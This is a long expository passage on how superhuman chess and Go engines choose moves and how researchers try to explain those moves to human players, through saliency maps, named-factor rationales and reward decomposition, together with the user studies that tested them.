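# Explaining the strategies of superhuman game-playing programs to human players

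## How superhuman game programs choose moves and why the moves need explaining

An engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go. The best engines have long been stronger than any human. The turning point came in chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, and in Go in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won a match against Lee Sedol, one of the great players of the time. Players now routinely study with engines. For any position, an engine gives them a move, a score for the position and a likely continuation. It gives no reason for the move, and often a strong player cannot work one out. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks humans can still disagree with an engine, "but we have lost the ability to explain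 why".

Players express strength as an Elo rating, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 rating points predicts a score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out that because most games at the top of chess are draws, the ratings of strong programs are closer together than in Go or shogi (Japanese chess).

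Go has a more tangible measure of strength, the handicap. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat the open-source engine KataGo by two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start, worth roughly 18 points. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed about the match in *go lives*, estimates that professionals given the same head start against another engine, FineArt, still lose about nine games in ten.

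### Evaluation and search

An engine's strength comes from evaluation and tree search. Evaluation means judging a position as it stands. Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies and evaluating the resulting positions.

Until 2017 the strongest chess engines used evaluations built by hand. The 2016 version of the open-source engine Stockfish, as Silver and colleagues describe it, turned a position s into a list of features φ(s), such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. It then evaluated the position as a weighted sum of those features, v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw, where w is the list of weights. Its search used these evaluations to compute a minimax value, which is the value reached if each side picks its best option at every turn. Alpha-beta pruning skipped branches that provably could not change the result.

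DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a single neural network that takes in the position s and outputs (p, v) = f_θ(s). The vector p gives every move a probability, and v estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. People usually speak of a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning. These were separate networks in AlphaGo, but AlphaZero combines them into one.

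The network starts out random and the program plays against itself, 44 million games in the case of chess. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of a game and π records how the search divided its visits among the moves. (The last term just keeps the parameters small.) So the value output comes to predict who wins, and the policy output comes to predict which moves the search will settle on. Nothing in the formula rewards the network for having reasons that a person could name.

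In the full evaluation of December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network. AlphaZero's method is general, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

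### One decision, step by step

AlphaZero looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The network first assigns a probability to each legal move in the current position. The program then runs simulations, hundreds or many thousands of them. Each one starts from the current position and walks down the tree of moves, and at every step it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

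Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, P is the policy probability, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the new value in the average for each move along the path.

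Suppose a position has two legal moves and c is 1. The policy output gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 100 visits, the search has tried A 80 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B 20 times, with an average of 0.15. The formula gives A about 0.20 and B about 0.25, so the next simulation explores B. The policy probabilities guide the search early on and count for less as visits increase. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

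A figure in the 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues shows AlphaZero's search during a game against Stockfish, just after Black played 29...Qf8. It shows the ten most visited positions after 100 simulations, after 1,000, and so on up to a million. The search explores one pawn advance, 30.c6, but AlphaZero eventually plays another, 30.d5. A reader can follow the estimates and see where the visits went, but can't see what is wrong with 30.c6 in terms a player could use next time.

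### What the engine reports

Chess engines usually report their evaluation in centipawns (cp), or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means the position is about as good as being a pawn up. The chess site Lichess converts centipawns into a chance of winning with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·cp)), which Cui and colleagues also use. The formula gives a 59% chance of winning at +100 and about 75% at +300. In the 2017 match, Stockfish resigned after ten moves in a row at −900, which converts to a 3.5% chance. AlphaZero, which estimates the result of the game instead of an advantage in pawns, resigned at a 5% chance of winning.

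The engine also shows the principal variation next to the number. This is the sequence of best moves it predicts for both sides. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from AlphaZero. Most players with White would capture with the rook on h5 and keep playing on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1. The main line begins 37.Qc1 Kg7 38.Re1 Qe5 and runs for fifteen single moves, up to 44.Nb3, where White is better. The researchers explain that the queen move is meant to regroup the pieces towards the other side of the board, but a player who had only the moves would have to work that out alone.

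### Move 37

The most famous unexplained move by a game program is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally make this move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take a lot of solid territory underneath. DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Some of those watching suspected a glitch, according to Quartz's *It’s not a human move*. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by 4–1.

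After the match, Google announced that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. This much-repeated estimate came from AlphaGo's own calculations, according to Google Arts & Culture. It measures how surprising the move was, and it would have been just as low for a terrible move.

There is better evidence that move 37 was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzes the game with KataGo, a later engine, which would make one exchange first and then play the same move. But KataGo is also opaque, so its agreement only gives a player reason to ask why the move was good. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. That is closer to a reason, but it is hindsight, and it doesn't establish that anything like this figured in AlphaGo's search at move 37.

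Players eventually got detailed explanations from other players. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016), in the American Go E-Journal, reported that three professionals, Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, had written commentaries on the games that drew on AlphaGo's assessments. Such commentary consists of rationales, which are reasons for a move given in ordinary language and need not describe the program's inner workings. Meanwhile, professionals were already copying some of AlphaGo's openings, even though, according to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017), no one fully understood how some of them led to victory.

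### Where the reason gets lost

If a player asks why the natural move is wrong, the principal variation doesn't show why, because it starts with the engine's own move. The answer lies in the many lines that the engine rejected. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that for a single decision a grandmaster looks at hundreds of moves, AlphaZero at tens of thousands and a conventional engine at tens of millions. A quiet move may be best because thirty alternatives each fail for a different reason, and then no short line can explain the choice.

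MCTS makes a move's score harder to explain because no single line produces it. In a minimax search, the score comes from the position at the end of the principal variation, so a reader can play through the line and examine that position. AlphaZero averages over everything it has searched below the move. Silver and colleagues explain in the 2017 paper that a network's evaluation errors tend to cancel in an average, whereas minimax carries the largest error up to the decision.

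The reason for a move can also be lost in the evaluation. With the old Stockfish, one could in principle print the terms of the sum and see that, say, king safety made the difference, though the terms would describe a position many moves away from the one on the board. A learned evaluation has no such terms. Morse, in the interview with Lantz, calls KataGo's evaluation a "black box" that turns information from the whole board into one judgement, and thinks this judgement is the main thing that separates engines from people. In Morse's opinion, Shin calculated better than KataGo in their match. This is one teacher's reading of three games, but if it is right, human players would not get what they are missing from longer variations.

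Earlier Go engines reported only a winning percentage. KataGo also estimates the margin in points, and Morse says in the interview that this made it more useful for study straight away. The estimate came with no explanation, but it helped because people already judge Go positions in points.

How much an explanation can help may depend on where the engine's advantage comes from. Schut and colleagues list three possibilities: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not have yet. If a move is right only because of an enormous calculation, the calculation may be all there is to explain. If the move rests on an unfamiliar concept, like those the researchers searched for in AlphaZero, there is a concept to teach, though it may not have a name.

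### One move or a whole strategy

Explaining why a program played 30.d5 is different from explaining how it handles similar positions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a single action, a particular sequence of play, or the agent's whole policy. Reinforcement learning is the kind of trial-and-error training that produced AlphaZero, and a policy is a complete strategy that assigns a move to every possible position. No one could read a full list of those moves, so an explanation of a strategy has to be selective. An accurate explanation may still not help much during a game. For example, "It gives up material for active pieces" fairly describes AlphaZero's style but doesn't tell a player which piece to give up in a given position. An explanation of a single move is more specific, but it may be useless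 as soon as the opponent replies unexpectedly.

Many of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that researchers produce them after training, for a program that was not designed to be understood. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what actually led the program to its move. The complete record of a search, together with the network's parameters, is as faithful as possible, but no one can learn chess from it. A good coach's rationale for the same move might help a student a great deal even if it has nothing to do with the program's computation. Cui and colleagues use "faithful" somewhat differently, for a description that preserves the engine's strategy well enough for a player to find the intended moves. Such a description could still be wrong about how the engine arrived at those moves.

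Whether a rationale is faithful may not matter much to a student who only wants to play better, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to believe the engine. If the network has misjudged a position, a commentator who assumes the engine's move is good can probably still find reasons to praise it.

### Four things a study can measure

Studies with human players can test whether an explanation is useful in at least four senses. The easiest to measure is satisfaction, meaning whether readers found the explanation clear and convincing. But people who could not find the move themselves are poorly placed to notice what an explanation leaves out. Cui and colleagues warn that a description can sound plausible yet omit key details and lead to very bad play.

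Researchers can instead compare how well people play with and without the explanation in front of them. This tests whether the explanation contains usable information but not whether people understand it, because they could get a perfect score by following an arrow that points at the best move.

Unaided performance is how well people play after the explanations are gone. The test positions have to be new so that players can't answer from memory, and a comparison group is desirable because people also improve with practice. Schut and colleagues measured unaided performance by testing grandmasters before and after showing them AlphaZero's moves. An explanation could score well on this measure and badly on satisfaction, for instance if it made players work out most of the answer for themselves.

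The fourth outcome is appropriate trust, which means following the engine when it is right and declining when it is wrong. A study that includes only good advice cannot measure this, because players who always followed the engine would appear to have ideal trust. Superhuman engines do make mistakes. Morse mentions enthusiasts who collect positions in which KataGo misreads whether a group of stones lives or dies. Readers might well enjoy a fluent paragraph praising whatever move the engine recommends, and they would score highly while it was on the screen. But they could still be no better at choosing a move without it, and they would repeat the engine's mistake in a position it had misread.

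## Highlighting the pieces and squares behind a move

Chess teachers have long encouraged players to imagine removing a piece from the board and ask what would change, as Spinnato (2025) notes in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*. A saliency map is a picture of the position that marks the pieces or squares that most influenced a decision. A computer usually makes one in the same way, by removing pieces and checking what changes.

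In the technique called perturbation, the engine first evaluates the position as it stands. A script then removes one piece, runs the engine again and scores that piece's square by the difference between the two outputs. It puts the piece back and repeats this for every other piece except the kings, which every legal chess position must have. It then colours each square according to its score. With 24 pieces on the board besides the kings, this takes 25 runs, including the first. The script uses only the engine's outputs, so it can explain a hand-built evaluation as easily as a neural network.

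The hard part is deciding which outputs to compare. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, worked with video games and blurred one small patch of the screen at a time. They used two scores:

S_π = ½‖π(s) − π(s′)‖²

S_V = ½(V(s) − V(s′))²

Here s is the original state and s′ the altered one, π lists the program's preferences among all its actions, and V is its estimate of future reward. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, covered up whole objects in the game Ms. Pac-Man, such as a ghost, and took the change in the value of the chosen action a:

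S = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

Q(s, a) is the reward the program expects if it takes action a in state s.

### Why a missing queen changes everything

In chess, these scores mostly show which pieces are valuable. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) removed pieces from about half a million positions in grandmaster games. Removing a white queen changed Stockfish 17's evaluation by 810 centipawns on average, compared with 156 for a white pawn. So a map based on the raw change will highlight the queens in most positions, whatever the move.

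*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. The move works because a knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's own queen plays no part, but both of the older methods highlight it. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes another bishop move more attractive without affecting the one Stockfish played, so a method based on all the moves together will wrongly highlight the pawn.

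Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has a term for each problem. The specificity term measures whether the removal hurts the chosen move, â, more than it hurts the alternatives. It turns the values of the moves into shares that add up to 1, and takes the drop in the share of â:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The sum covers moves that are legal both before and after the removal. If every move loses the same amount, the shares don't change and Δp is zero.

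The relevance term measures whether the removal reshuffles the other moves. It leaves out â, works out the shares of the remaining moves, and compares them before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

P_rem(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_{a′≠â} exp Q(s, a′), for a ≠ â

D_KL = Σ_{a≠â} P_rem(s′, a) · log[P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

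K is 1 if the other moves keep their relative standing, and falls towards 0 as they change places. The saliency of the square is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In this invented example, an engine values move A at 2 pawns, B at 1 and C at 0, and plays A. The table shows what happens when the script removes three different pieces.

| Piece removed | New values of A, B, C | Drop in A's value | Δp | K | SARFA score |
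|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's queen | −6, −7, −8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The knight that makes A work | −1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |
| A black pawn that was stopping C | 2, 1, 4 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The raw drop ranks the queen first, while SARFA gives the queen a score of zero and ranks the knight first. Removing the pawn doesn't change move A's value, but A's share falls because move C improves. The relevance term lowers the pawn's score from 0.71 to 0.51, which is still enough to colour its square. The units also matter, because A would start with a share of practically 100% if the engine supplied these values in centipawns.

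Puri and colleagues checked the maps by asking three players rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA matched their choices better than the older methods, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But this tests whether the maps agree with strong humans, and Stockfish may have chosen its moves for other reasons.

### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

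Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people find moves. They gave fifteen chess puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800 to 40 players rated 1600 to 2000. Each puzzle came without a map or with a map from one of the three methods.

| Condition | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
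| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players' success rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher with SARFA's maps than with no map, and they were about ten seconds faster. If the 600 attempts were split equally among the four conditions, each percentage is based on about 150 attempts, so the gain is probably not luck, though the table gives no margins of error.

I find the other two rows more surprising.

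Players did worse with the other two kinds of map than with no map, even though the engine that produced them had found the right answer. Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus's maps often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They describe Iyer's maps as "marginally better" than none, but their table shows the opposite. Both older methods came from work on video games, and Puri's team wrote its own version of Iyer's for the comparison.

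The study measured the map's benefit only while it was on the screen. A map that colours three pieces out of twenty-five shows a player where to look, which can be most of what they need to solve a puzzle with one correct move. Nobody tested whether the players did better on new puzzles afterwards. The study also didn't include maps for bad moves, so we can't draw conclusions about trust from it.

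The older methods had mixed results in their original use, which was helping people understand the program. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students two agents playing Breakout, one of which had learned to rely on hints planted in the image. The share of students who picked the other agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps, though everyone watched the videos without maps first. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next turn. Those with maps were right 58.0% of the time and those with ordinary screenshots 56.5%, not a significant difference.

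### Stories that the tests did not bear out

A saliency map needs interpreting, and people are quick to invent an explanation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment supporting them.

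Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good programs dig a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the program has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight faded if the tunnel moved left and grew stronger if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

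In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score, suggesting that the program used it to find its way. When the researchers altered the score, the program played worse by varying amounts, but the highlight hardly changed, so its brightness didn't show how much the score mattered. They concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which then need testing.

These experiments used only Atari games, and according to Saulières, most work on saliency for game agents does the same. Board games avoid part of the problem, since removing a knight produces another chess position rather than a smudged image. But Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the thing under study. Removing a queen is surely one of these, because it also opens lines and may expose the king.

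In chess, too, people add a story to what the map shows. In one example from Puri and colleagues, Stockfish gives up its queen on h7, and the map highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. The researchers explain that after the king takes the queen, the rook gives checkmate on h5 while the bishop guards the escape square g6. This is a good explanation, but the map only highlighted the three pieces, and people who understood the combination added the rest.

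One reply to this criticism is to test the maps without relying on anyone's interpretation. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, which should drastically change a faithful map. Greydanus's maps changed little when the researchers randomized the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the action. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this problem, which supports Puri's complaint about methods that mix all the actions.

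Huber and colleagues also hid the whole screen and uncovered the most salient pixels first, to see how quickly the program returned to its original choice. SARFA did best at finding what mattered for the choice of action, but no method did well in every version of the test. The results depended on whether the researchers covered the screen with black or with random noise.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to interpret saliency maps more rigorously. They add up each object's saliency over many images, compare agents under controlled conditions, and check whether differences in the maps accompany differences in behaviour. Their examples are video games and simulated human bodies.

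### Newer maps for chess and Go

Removing one piece at a time has a weakness that SARFA shares. If two rooks both guard a square, removing either one may change nothing, and neither gets any credit. Spinnato deals with this by removing many combinations of pieces and computing Shapley values, a way of dividing up a joint result that comes from game theory. The contribution of piece i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

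where n is the number of pieces apart from the kings, S runs over every set of the other pieces, and f is White's chance of winning with only those pieces and the kings on the board. In other words, φ_i is the average difference the piece makes across all those boards. The contributions add up to the gap between the engine's evaluation and 0.5, the value of a board with only the two kings.

This method can reveal things a player might miss. In one position, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because, without it, White could give checkmate in some of the altered positions. But the number of combinations doubles with every piece, and Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces, which takes five minutes to compute. Many of the altered positions could never arise from the game. The values also explain the engine's evaluation, not its choice of move. In a famous position where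 the best move is a quiet king move, the method can't assign the king a value because the king can't be removed. Spinnato has not yet tested the maps with learners.

In some neural networks, a shortcut is to display the attention weights, internal values that control how much each part of the input affects the processing of another part. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) does this on Go boards and matches the weights to familiar ideas, such as which stones will survive and which territory is still open. The matches are suggestive but come from a few selected positions.

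There is some evidence from chess that attention maps can mislead people about which pieces a model's move depends on. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image-generating model to draw chess moves, though it is far from superhuman. In puzzles where the model could win an enemy piece, removing that piece weakened its chosen move by 0.67 on the researchers' scale, while removing other enemy pieces weakened it by 0.05. Yet the model's attention to the two kinds of piece was nearly the same, at 1.15 and 1.05 times chance, and the small difference was already there before the model learned chess.

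Go players may also know KataGo's ownership map, which shades each point according to who is likely to own it, from +1 for Black to −1 for White. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses these forecasts to study positions. The map is not a saliency map, because it shows predicted territory but not which stones led the engine to a move.

### Where the pieces are going

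A saliency map of the current chess position can pick out pieces that matter only later. In one puzzle, Razlighi's model sacrifices a rook to force checkmate in three moves. When the researchers removed pieces one at a time, they found that the sacrifice depended on the queen that gives the final checks, and on the bishop and pawn that cover the king's escape squares. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that saliency maps explain a decision from the current state alone and leave out the agent's plan or goal, which is a little too strong for chess.

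A saliency map can't show what the highlighted pieces will do, or in what order. It also leaves out empty squares, because there is no piece on them to remove. Puri and colleagues list this among SARFA's limitations, and it matters for plans, which are often about getting a piece to an empty square or opening a file. When AlphaZero played 37.Qc1 to regroup its pieces towards the other side of the board, a saliency map might have coloured the queen and the pieces that were to follow it, but it would have left the squares they were heading for blank.

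## Breaking a move's evaluation into named reasons

A map that colours a rook doesn't show whether the rook matters because it protects the king or because it stops a pawn. Older versions of Stockfish scored such reasons separately, in a hand-built evaluation that added up thirteen main factors. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) list them in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. Club players would recognise most of them: material, king safety, threats, space, mobility (roughly, how many safe squares the pieces can move to) and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop on their way to promotion.

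When an evaluation is a sum, the difference between two moves is a sum as well. If move a leads to position s_a and move b to position s_b, then

v(s_a) − v(s_b) = Σ_i w_i [φ_i(s_a) − φ_i(s_b)]

where φ_i is the value of factor i and w_i is its weight. If the passed-pawn term makes up most of the difference, then "it helps a passed pawn" is a reason to prefer a, and as far as the evaluation goes it is the true one. Spinnato's Shapley values split an evaluation by piece instead of by reason.

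### From a sum to a sentence

Das and Chernova (2020) turned this idea into a program in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*. Their Rationale-Generating Algorithm (RGA) starts once Stockfish has chosen a move, and breaks the evaluation behind the move into its factors. The raw values are hard to compare, because some factors routinely vary more than others. So the algorithm normalises each value x with the factor's average μ and standard deviation σ:

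z = (x − μ) / σ

Das and Chernova estimated these averages and deviations from 120 random positions with between 2 and 32 pieces. The algorithm then sorts the factors, keeps the top few and fills in a ready-made sentence for each, with different wording for factors that help and factors that hurt. If the player proposes a move in the bottom third of legal moves, the program produces a warning in the same way.

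In this invented rook endgame, Stockfish pushes a white pawn to the seventh rank, one step from promotion. The values already include the weights.

| Factor | Value after the push | Average | Standard deviation | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Passed pawns | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| King danger | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Mobility has the largest raw value, but a score of 1.2 for passed pawns is much more unusual. If the algorithm keeps only one factor, the player reads something like "Push the pawn, because it brings a passed pawn closer to promotion."

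This reason is sensible, but it may not have decided the move. The pawn was already passed, and it would still be passed if White moved the rook instead. Suppose the rook move scores 1.1 for passed pawns and 0.6 for mobility. The push is better by only 0.1 on passed pawns but by 0.9 on mobility, so mobility accounts for most of the difference between the two moves. Das and Chernova say the selected factors are those that favour a move over its alternatives, but their pseudocode sorts only the chosen move's factors and never subtracts another move's scores from them. The early saliency methods went wrong with queens for much the same reason.

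The evaluation also lacks a factor for checkmate. Das and Chernova therefore made a second version, RGA+, which adds three factors from human knowledge of chess: whether the move leads to a capture, a check, or checkmate on this move or the next. These rank above all of Stockfish's own factors.

### Rationales and explanations

The word "rationale" comes from Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues' *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). In their usage, an explanation can expose a program's inner workings, in words or any other form, while a rationale only has to sound like what a person might say about the same action. They accept losing an accurate view of how the program decides in exchange for speed and readability.

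Their own rationales were for Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They asked players to pause after each action and say why they had taken it, then trained a neural network to turn game situations and actions into similar sentences. One version of the network received only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the frog, since a program can play well with this limited view. Another received the whole board, so it could mention traffic that had played no part in the program's decision. When the situation allowed, people preferred the more detailed rationales, which the second version was built to produce.

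There is more reason to think RGA's sentences are faithful, because the factors come from Stockfish's own sum. But Stockfish's decision also depends on its search. If the search finds a forced checkmate, Stockfish chooses it regardless of mobility, and the hand-written sentence about checkmate is closer to the real reason for the move than anything in the evaluation. This matters for interpreting the study that follows, because White could win every starting position in it in fewer than five moves.

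### Three days of endgames

Das and Chernova recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. All of them knew the rules of chess. The researchers excluded eight who missed a day or won every game, which left 60, and assigned people at random to four groups:

- None: practice without any help.
- Hints: the best move highlighted on the board.
- RGA: the highlighted move and a sentence based on Stockfish's factors.
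- RGA+: the same, with the extra knowledge about captures, checks and checkmate.

On each of three consecutive days, everyone played nine short endgames as White against Stockfish. The first three and last three were diagnostic games, played without help. In the middle three, players had whatever help their group received. The study measured performance only in the diagnostic games. All players got the same positions in the same order, and no position appeared twice.

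The first measure was the percentage of games won, with half a point for a tie or for reaching the limit of ten moves. The second was the quality of each move as a percentile:

100 · (k − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of legal moves and k is the move's rank, counting up from the worst. With 21 legal moves, the second-best move scores 95.

| Comparison | Win percentage | Move-quality percentile |
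|---|---|---|
| RGA against None | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| RGA against Hints | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| RGA+ against None | RGA+ better | RGA+ better |
| RGA+ against Hints | RGA+ better | No significant difference |
| RGA+ against RGA | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Explanations that only put Stockfish's factors into sentences had no measurable advantage over practising without help or seeing the best move. The significant gains came from RGA+. The groups performed similarly on the first day, but their results differed afterwards, with the RGA+ group improving the most.

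RGA+ did not do significantly better than RGA, so we can't conclude that the added expert knowledge explains its success. But with perhaps 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. No group received only the sentences about captures, checks and checkmate, so we also can't tell whether Stockfish's factors contributed to the success of RGA+. In positions a few moves from mate, a reminder to look for checks might have been enough.

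After each session, Das and Chernova asked the players whether they thought their performance had improved, and the ratings were more favourable than the results. The RGA+ group gave higher ratings than the None and Hints groups on the first day, when it was playing no better than they were. The RGA group gave higher ratings than the None group on the first two days, although it never played significantly better.

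A later study, *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), used Connect 4, in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. Seventy-five people played three scored games, then played with an expert program, then played three more scored games. Some got no information, some learned only the program's move, and some also learned how the move's value compared with the alternatives. Two other groups read named reasons, such as blocking an opponent's win or controlling the centre. For one group, the reasons came from rules that experts had written. For the other, they came from a trained model that picked the wrong reason about 14% of the time. The group given the model's reasons improved more than the three groups given no reasons, and about as much as the group given the experts' reasons.

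This is better evidence that naming a reason helps, though experts had chosen the reasons in advance and the program did not have to use them. The scoring also gave points for the same things the explanations mentioned, such as making three in a row, so players could raise their scores without necessarily winning more games.

Das and colleagues also found that people can be given too many reasons. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, almost every action had several reasons. Scores improved significantly only when the program both left out the less urgent reasons and merged repeated ones. This supports RGA's choice to keep just the top few factors.

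### Keeping a separate value for each kind of reward

Reward decomposition builds the named parts into a program before it learns. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a single expected reward, Q(s, a), for each action. With reward decomposition, programmers sort the rewards into types, and the agent learns a separate value for each type c. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, write this as

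R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so a bar chart of the separate values shows the numbers that determined its choice. These values also concern the future, unlike Stockfish's mobility factor, which describes the current position.

A chart with many bars can be hard to read. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues therefore look for a "minimum sufficient explanation", the fewest advantages that together outweigh all of an action's disadvantages. Suppose a program predicts that attacking one fort instead of another will earn 60 more points for destroying enemies and 15 more for damaging them, but lose 40 points for harming friends. The 60 points alone outweigh the 40, so the explanation needs to mention only the destroyed enemies.

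Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course on AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent, a tank, had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of the map. The agent learned from six types of reward, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

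People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone led to a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people with reward bars did better than people without them (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

Participants also learned different things from the two kinds of explanation. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. All eight who noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for attacking its friends, which it never did unless it had no other option, had seen reward bars. These predictions were left over from training, when the agent sometimes attacked at random. The faithful explanation exposed this flaw, which a plausible rationale for each attack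 would probably have hidden.

No group, however, showed any sign of getting better at predicting over the 14 decisions. On three of those decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best. One participant with neither correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The same researchers describe the mental effort as disproportionately high in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

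Reward bars have also helped people judge what other agents prefer, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that adding a summary of the agent's behaviour to the bars brought no overall improvement. But *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out that programmers must design the agent and its rewards to suit the method. That is awkward for a program like AlphaZero, whose only reward is the result of the game. Programmers could add rewards for winning pieces or attacking the king, but the program would then learn to pursue those things as well as to win.

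### Fitting a simple model to an engine

The original form of RGA can't explain the current Stockfish. Stockfish made a neural network its main evaluation in version 12, in 2020, and its developers removed the hand-built evaluation entirely in 2023, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Adopting the network immediately added about 80 Elo points. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that the network learned to predict the score that a moderately deep search using the old evaluation would return.

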